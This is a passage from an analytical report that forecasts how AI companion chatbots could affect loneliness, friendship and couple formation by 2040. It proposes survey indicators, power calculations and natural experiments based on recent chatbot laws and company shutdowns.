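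People who choose an AI partner may have been unlikely to find a human one anyway. If a man hasn't been on a date for five years, his Replika girlfriend may have little effect on his chances of meeting someone. A survey could show that users of AI partners are 30% less likely than other singles to form a couple, even if the AI partners had no effect.

If births fell in proportion to new couples, 3% fewer new couples would reduce a fertility rate of 1.6 children per woman, roughly the American level, to 1.55, and 6% fewer would reduce it to 1.50. The actual declines may be smaller, since some people would meet a partner later and still have the children they wanted. AI companions are therefore unlikely to become the main cause of low birth rates, which were falling long before chatbots existed. A lasting 3% fall in births would still matter in a country where births are already low.

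### What could make the effects larger

These sums treat each user separately, but a meeting involves at least two people. If a woman spends an hour less with her sister because she is talking to ChatGPT, her sister loses an hour too. If few people use AI companions and users mostly see friends one at a time, this could double the average loss from 1.8 to 3.6 minutes a day. The loss could be greater if one person's absence makes a whole group stop meeting, as when a savings club closes. It could be smaller if the sister calls someone else instead.

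Effects could also build up over the years. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who were one SD apart in intensity of use at the start were 0.32 SD apart in how much they used chatbots for companionship a year later. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, giving up AI reduced loneliness by about 0.2 SD among people with older ChatGPT accounts. If use typically raised loneliness by that much and 30% of adults were users, 21.8% of adults would be lonely instead of 20.9%.

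For couples, a steady effect builds up less than one might expect. Suppose that 10% of singles find a partner each year, so that about 35% are still single after ten years. Among people with an AI partner, the yearly rate would be 7% and about 48% would still be single. If one single person in ten had an AI partner throughout, the overall share would be

0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 48% ≈ 36%

The total barely changes, although the difference is large for people with an AI partner. The total would change more only if AI partners became more common, or if people became less willing to date the longer they had one.

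Children could be affected differently from adults because they are still learning how to make friends. If a 13-year-old takes every quarrel to a chatbot, the harm may not appear until years later, when she finds it hard to settle an argument with a flatmate or boyfriend. Bates Ramirez points out that the trial by OpenAI and MIT excluded people under 18. An effect of 0.10 SD in adults who already had friends when ChatGPT appeared is therefore weak evidence about the effect on people who grow up with it. This gap is probably the main weakness of the bounds on loneliness and friendship.

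Better products could raise every input at once. More people might want an AI companion that looked like a person on a video call and remembered ten years of conversations, and they might use it for longer. Making chatbots warmer may not increase attachment much, since Kirk and colleagues estimated that typical 2025 models were already close to the warmth that produced the most attachment. Improvements could also help people's relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who ran Replika, said she wanted it to "help you connect with other people in your life". If an app introduced its lonely users to each other, it would be partly a channel between people, and some of these losses could turn into gains.

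### Low, middle and high cases for 2040

The best published forecast of AI companionship comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked them what share of American adults would say they used AI for companionship at least once a day. The median forecast was 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2040.

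The 2030 forecast may come true partly because of how pollsters ask the question. The experts saw AP-NORC's 6% as the starting point, and that poll asked only about companionship. But the panel's rules allow the forecast to be checked against a poll that also covers emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. In the February survey, emotional support was 2.5 times as common as companionship (10% compared with 4%). The experts forecast the same 2.5-fold increase, from 6% to 15%. A broader question could therefore produce as much apparent growth as they forecast, even if nobody changed their behaviour.

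The experts' figure for 2040 is still a reasonable middle case. The table compares the inputs for three cases with what researchers have measured so far. The 30% is the experts' forecast, and the 0.10 SD comes from Zhao and colleagues' trial. All the other inputs for 2040 are assumptions.

| Input | Measured so far | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use an AI companion daily | 6% or fewer | 10% | 30% | 50% |
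| Minutes of use a day | Not measured | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Minutes of contact displaced per minute of use | Not measured | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rise in users' loneliness | 0.10 SD, for general-purpose assistants | None | 0.10 SD | 0.30 SD |
| Singles with an AI partner | About 2% of online adults had recent romantic chats | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Reduction in couples they form | Not measured | 10% | 30% | 50% |

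The high case uses 0.30 SD, the top of the margin of error for loneliness two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial ended. The next table shows the results of each case. For couples, the higher figure assumes that every withdrawal leaves someone else without a partner.

| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who are lonely, starting from 20% | 20.0% | 20.9% | 24.7% |
| Contact lost per adult | 0.2 minutes a day | 1.8 minutes a day | 15 minutes a day |
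| Fall in new couples | 0.3% to 0.6% | 3% to 6% | 10% to 20% |

The high case is much less likely than the other two because everything has to go badly at once. About half of American adults would have to use an AI companion daily, which is as many as now use chatbots at all. Even then, loneliness would stay well below 30%. But the loss of contact would be more than half as large as the fall in time with friends between 2003 and 2019, and the fall in new couples would be a serious social change. Forecasters who worry about extreme outcomes should therefore pay more attention to friendship and courtship than to average loneliness.

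The middle case leans towards harm because it assumes that AI companions make people lonelier, while the trials that introduced companions found no clear sign of this. It also assumes high use. More American adults would have to use a chatbot daily for company by 2040 than now use one daily for any purpose, which is about a quarter of them. Two thirds of adults who don't use chatbots say they are unlikely to start within a year, though many people who dismissed online dating in 2005 later tried it or saw their children try it.

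Other forecasts and industry figures are less helpful. In Talker Research's poll, 44% of adults expected people to form genuine emotional relationships with AI, but some users would say they already have. Bates Ramirez reports that more than 660 million people have chatted with XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot, since 2014, but that total includes anyone who tried it once. The expert panel's forecast is better because a poll could prove it wrong. However, it covers only how many people will use AI for company, so it could be exactly right in either the low or the high case for friendships and couples.

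## Early indicators to track

If AI companions are harming relationships, official figures on loneliness and marriage will probably be among the last to change. Other measures should change years earlier, and several new laws and company policies let researchers see what happens when people lose access to a companion.

### Why national loneliness and marriage figures come late

In the middle case for 2040, AI companions raise the share of adults who are lonely by 0.9 percentage points. Spread evenly over 14 years, that is

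0.9 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.06 points a year

A survey of 5,000 people has a margin of error about 25 times as large as the rise. Even if statisticians detected it, they would have to rule out every other change since 2026 as the cause.

Marriage figures would show an effect late because couples often marry three or four years after they meet, even when they met through a dating site. If a man starts talking to an AI girlfriend in 2027 instead of going on dates, the effect might not appear in marriage figures until 2031 or later. People were also marrying later long before chatbots, so a small extra delay would be hard to detect.

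A good early indicator changes before rates of loneliness and singlehood do. People first spend more hours with a chatbot, then perhaps confide less in friends, then see them less, and then become lonelier or stay single. Researchers also need to measure the indicator the same way each year, because a change in how interviewers ran one survey made it look as if people had far fewer confidants than before.

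Finally, it should separate rival forecasts. People who think AI companions are harmless and people who think they will ruin friendship both expect more downloads, so a rise in downloads shouldn't change anyone's mind. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if forecast A is right ÷ chance if forecast B is right)

If the odds of serious displacement start at 1 to 3, a result three times as likely with displacement as without it should raise them to even. Download figures are about as likely with displacement as without it, so they should barely change the odds.

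### Eight indicators

The thresholds in the table are judgements. Where possible, they follow the low, middle and high cases.

| Indicator | Source and frequency | Would raise the forecast of harm | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use among the heaviest tenth of users | Surveys of users, at irregular intervals | They start at 20 hours a week or more | They still start at about 12 hours in 2028 |
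| Whom people confide in first | New question in a yearly national survey | AI gains 2 points in a year, mainly from friends and family | AI's share is flat, or grows only as fewer people turn to nobody |
| Users' time with people, compared with similar non-users | American Time Use Survey, yearly, with a new question about AI | Users are 10 or more minutes a day behind | No gap after three years of diaries |
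| New friends and partners in the past year | How Couples Meet surveys, every few years, with new questions | Single users find partners over 30% less often | Under 10% less often |
| Loneliness gap between people with few and many close ties | New yearly panel of users and non-users | Gap widens by 0.1 SD more among users | Gap narrows among users |
| Effects in the second and third years | Further rounds of existing studies | Giving up AI lowers long-term users' loneliness by 0.2 SD or more | By 0.05 SD or less |
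| Growth after better voice, memory or robot bodies | Repeats of the Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey | Companionship use grows by half within 18 months | No growth after two major launches |
| Dating among teenagers | Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of American pupils | Dating falls faster among users of AI companions | Users and non-users follow the same trend |

Regular surveys currently provide figures only on adoption and teenage dating, and linking the two would require adding a question about AI companions to the dating surveys. The Time Use Survey records whom people were with, but not whether they use AI companions. Tracking the other indicators would require new survey questions or the continuation of existing studies.

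The hours of the heaviest users matter because averages hide them. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three quarters of them with a general-purpose assistant. They averaged about 5.5 hours a week, with an SD of 7.5. Nobody can chat for less than zero hours, so an SD larger than the average means that a few people use AI far more than the rest. If the hours follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for such lopsided data, the spread on the log scale is

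σ = √ln(1 + (7.53 ÷ 5.5)²) ≈ 1.03

and the heaviest tenth start at

5.5 × e^(1.28σ − σ²/2) ≈ 12 hours a week

Heavy users would account for about 40% of all hours spent with AI companions. Their use could double while the typical user's stayed at about three hours a week.

The same study is a reason to leave depth of attachment off the list. Sahandi and Banks sorted users into five groups, from those who treated AI as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. Users with closer bonds felt much more cared for, but closeness was only weakly linked to loneliness.

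To find out whether users see less of other people, researchers should compare them with non-users of similar age, with similar jobs and living arrangements, who ideally saw as much of other people before the users started. Zhang and colleagues couldn't adjust for earlier social contact. Time Use Survey data don't allow this either, because each person keeps a diary for only one day.

The Time Use Survey also has limited power. Suppose that 8,000 people keep a diary each year, that 800 of them use an AI companion daily, and that the SD of time spent socialising is 100 minutes. The smallest difference the survey could reliably detect is

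2.8 × 100 × √(1/800 + 1/7,200) ≈ 10 minutes a day

In the high case, each user loses 30 minutes of contact a day, which researchers could detect with one year of diaries. In the middle case, the loss is 6 minutes a day, which would take about three years of diaries to detect.

Large enough samples are harder to get for studying whether people find a partner. If 10% of single people normally find a partner each year and 7% of those with an AI partner do, researchers need about 1,350 people in each group to detect the difference. With only about 2% of people using AI for romantic chat, a general survey would need roughly 68,000 single people to include that many users. Researchers will have to recruit users separately, and should ask them how often they dated before they started using the chatbot.

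Testing whether isolated people lose the most requires an even larger sample. A study needs about 3,100 people to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, and about 12,500 to detect a 0.1 SD difference between the effects on people with few close ties and people with many. No single study of AI companions is close to that size, but several could pool their data if they all asked the same question about close ties before people started using a companion.

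Whether effects last is the indicator that best separates a forecast based on the home internet, where early harm faded, from one in which harm builds up. Zhang and colleagues finished their second survey of Character.AI users in May 2026, so they could run a third in 2027. If they kept the same share of people as last time, they would have

439 × 0.37 ≈ 163 people

which is enough to detect only correlations of about 0.22 or more. A better option is to repeat Zhao's trial, in which people gave up AI for two weeks, with enough people who have used AI for three years or longer.

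Online dating use appeared to level off but later rose again, so growth in AI companion use after a new product is released is a useful indicator. Increased use among people who had earlier said they would never use a chatbot for company would be more informative than extra hours from existing users.

Teenage dating should respond to AI companions sooner than marriage does, because couples usually marry years after they meet. But dating can also fall because teenagers spend more time gaming or go out less, so a national decline alone is weak evidence of an effect from companions. Comparing users with non-users is more useful, especially if researchers know which pupils were dating before they tried a companion.

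### A survey question about confiding

No regular national survey yet shows how often people turn to AI before they turn to a person. Two questions would be enough:

> Think of the last time something important was worrying you. Who or what did you turn to first?
>
> Husband, wife or partner / Another family member / A friend / Someone else, such as a colleague or doctor / An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Replika / Nobody
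>
> In the week after that, who or what else did you turn to? Choose all that apply.

The second question would offer the same choices. It would distinguish a woman who tells ChatGPT about a health scare and then calls her sister from one who tells only ChatGPT. Everyone would get both questions, including people who choose "nobody", so respondents can't learn to shorten the interview by giving a particular answer. The questions should come early, before people get tired.

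The wording leaves out "companionship", a word that many people who confide in ChatGPT might not use for what they do. It also refers to one occasion, which is easier to remember than a typical month.

If the share of people who turn first to AI with a worry rises and the share who turn to nobody falls by the same amount, chatbots may be reaching people who would have kept the worry to themselves, rather than displacing friends and family. Forecasters should worry more if the shares for friends and family fall and most people who choose AI don't tell another person within a week. If the share choosing AI rose from 5% one year to 7% the next, a survey as precise as Pew's would show the rise clearly, because its margin of error at 5% would be about 0.7 points.

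### Laws and company limits as natural experiments

A natural experiment occurs when something outside researchers' control, such as a law, changes what some people can do and leaves similar people unaffected. The main problem in studies of users is that lonely people may seek out chatbots. A natural experiment helps with this because a law doesn't depend on how lonely any one user is.

Comparing whole populations will rarely work, though. About 12% of American teenagers have used chatbots for emotional support. If a law lowered their loneliness by 0.10 SD and affected nobody else, the average teenager's loneliness would fall by only

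0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012 SD

Detecting that would take about 109,000 teenagers in each group. If researchers recruited existing users before the law took effect, they would need about 1,600 per group.

**Character.AI's limit on minors.** On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit these users to two hours a day, then reduce the limit over the following weeks. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* says the phase-out began in the United States on 24 November and then spread to other countries. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives 25 November as the date there, so the gap between the two countries is too short for studying effects on friendship.

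The better comparison is between people just under 18 and people just over it. Turning 18 changes much else, including school and where people live, so researchers should check whether 17- and 18-year-olds differ more than they did before the limit, which requires surveys from before November 2025. Teenagers could also still make videos and stories with the characters or move to another chatbot, which complicates the comparison. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17 in August 2026, with stronger protections around romantic chats, and this complicates it further.

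Character.AI's adult users may soon provide another test. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. On 2 December it named a winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which plans to keep the platform running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). State regulators are resisting the sale, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives 7 and 8 December as the dates of the court hearing.

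Researchers had no warning before Replika changed in 2023, but they have warning that Character.AI may close or change sharply under its new owner. A team that surveyed Character.AI users now could compare them with Replika users if either happened. The survey would be cheap, and it could serve as the first round of a panel study even if nothing happened.

**New York's companion law.** Since 5 November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users of all ages that they aren't talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Researchers could compare adult users in New York with those in New Jersey or Pennsylvania, before and after that date. They would probably find little effect, because someone who chats for 45 minutes a day will see only the opening reminder,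 and most users already know that Replika isn't human. A finding of no effect on loneliness would be evidence about the reminders, but very weak evidence about the effects of companions themselves.

**California's SB 243 and Adam's Law.** SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), it required operators to remind users they knew to be minors to take a break every three hours, and to take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content for those users. SB 243 is about as weak a test as New York's law. But on 10 September 2026 California's governor signed a much stronger law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors, and most of its new duties begin on 1 July 2027.

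From July 2027, chatbots in California that admit children must turn off memory between conversations by default. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* says the default settings also include time limits and no notifications, and that only a parent can change them. Operators will be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates children from friends and family. Researchers could compare teenage users in California with those in other states, before and after the change. If the Californians use companions much less once memory is off, memory is probably an important part of the appeal, and better memory could produce the next surge in use.

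Other states may not stay unaffected for long. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, and companies may find it easier to apply California's settings everywhere. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the governor also signed a ban on "addictive" social media for teenagers on the same day as Adam's Law. If Californian teenagers start seeing more of their friends, researchers will have to work out which law was responsible. A larger change among those who had used a companion would be one clue that it was Adam's Law.

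China's government issued **rules on human-like AI** on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. If users show signs of dependence, companies must remind them every two hours how long they have been chatting. The rules exempt work assistants, education and customer service.

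Several companies went further than the rules required and withdrew companions from adults too. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. Alibaba closed Qianwen's on 15 July, and ByteDance closed Doubao's the same day but gave users until 15 October to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang.

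These closures allow the best comparison, because adults lost a companion for reasons unrelated to their own lives. Qianwen's users lost theirs at once, while Doubao's could take their chat history elsewhere. If Qianwen's users then spent more time with people than Doubao's did, the companion had probably been displacing that time. If they only became lonelier, they had probably been getting comfort from the companion that they couldn't easily replace. But other apps reported an influx of users from both services, so many people may have lost a particular companion without giving up AI company. Researchers would also need data from before July, or would have to rely on people's memories of how often they saw friends.

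### Two forecasting questions

A useful forecasting question names the source, the threshold and the date, so that people who disagree now can't also disagree about who was right. The first concerns adoption:

Will the Pew Research Center find, in a survey conducted in 2028, that at least 6% of US adults use chatbots for companionship? This forecast should be settled by 30 June 2029. It is void if Pew changes the February 2026 wording or answer choices, or doesn't ask about companionship.

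The February 2026 figure was 4%. The expert panel's median forecast, a rise in daily companionship from 6% in July 2025 to 15% at the end of 2030, implies growth of about 18.5% a year. If any use of chatbots for companionship grew at the same rate, by the middle of 2028 it would reach

4% × 1.185^2.4 ≈ 6%

The panel's forecast therefore implies roughly even odds. A result of 4% would suggest that the forecast rises too quickly, while 10% would make the high case more plausible.

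The second question concerns displacement:

Will a preregistered randomized trial, published by 31 December 2029, find at the 5% significance level that people who stop using AI for at least two weeks have more in-person contact than a control group? The trial must include at least 1,000 adults who use AI for company every week. The first trial that qualifies settles the question, and the question is void if none does.

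Preregistered means that the researchers publish their plan before they see the results, which stops them from choosing the most striking outcome afterwards. The minimum size matters because Zhao's trial found an effect of 0.18 SD on in-person contact among people who mostly used ChatGPT for tasks. With 500 people in each group, the smallest effect a trial could reliably detect is

2.8 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.18 SD

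A smaller trial could easily give a "no" when the true answer was "yes". Even a larger trial could miss an effect well below 0.18 SD, so a "no" should lower the forecast probability of displacement, but not to zero.

### How the indicators could mislead

Changes in question wording are probably the most common problem, and they are the easiest to avoid. Zhang and colleagues first asked Character.AI users to pick one main purpose, then a year later asked them to rate each purpose separately. The second version is better, but nobody can compare the two sets of answers to tell whether companionship grew. The researchers had also asked people both times to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few words. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number whose descriptions suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. When a question needs improving, researchers should ask half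 the sample the old version and half the new one for a year.

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people. The question is too loaded to be worth repeating in later surveys, and a child who agreed might have been describing one bad afternoon or a whole year.

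Changes in who answers a survey can look like changes in people's lives. In Zhang's first survey of Character.AI users, 40.6% were single, compared with 51.9% of those who took part in the second. Much of that gap may have nothing to do with break-ups, because single people were more likely to return for the second survey. Surveys that recruit people through a companion app or a fan forum have a related problem, because they miss those who tried the app and left.

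Company figures are the hardest to check. The sale of Character.AI covers 21 million user accounts, but one person can have several and many may be dormant. A seller also has an incentive to quote total accounts rather than active users. Companies can also change a chatbot without telling anyone. Zhang and colleagues couldn't find out whether Character.AI had altered its models or moderation during their study, so they can't rule out an effect on their results.

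New laws may produce better data, though perhaps not for the public. China's rules require companion services to report their number of users, hours of use and users' ages to provincial regulators when they launch and when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Adam's Law requires independent audits, whose findings go to California's attorney general. If either government released figures on hours of use, forecasters could check the heaviest users' hours without relying on surveys or company announcements.
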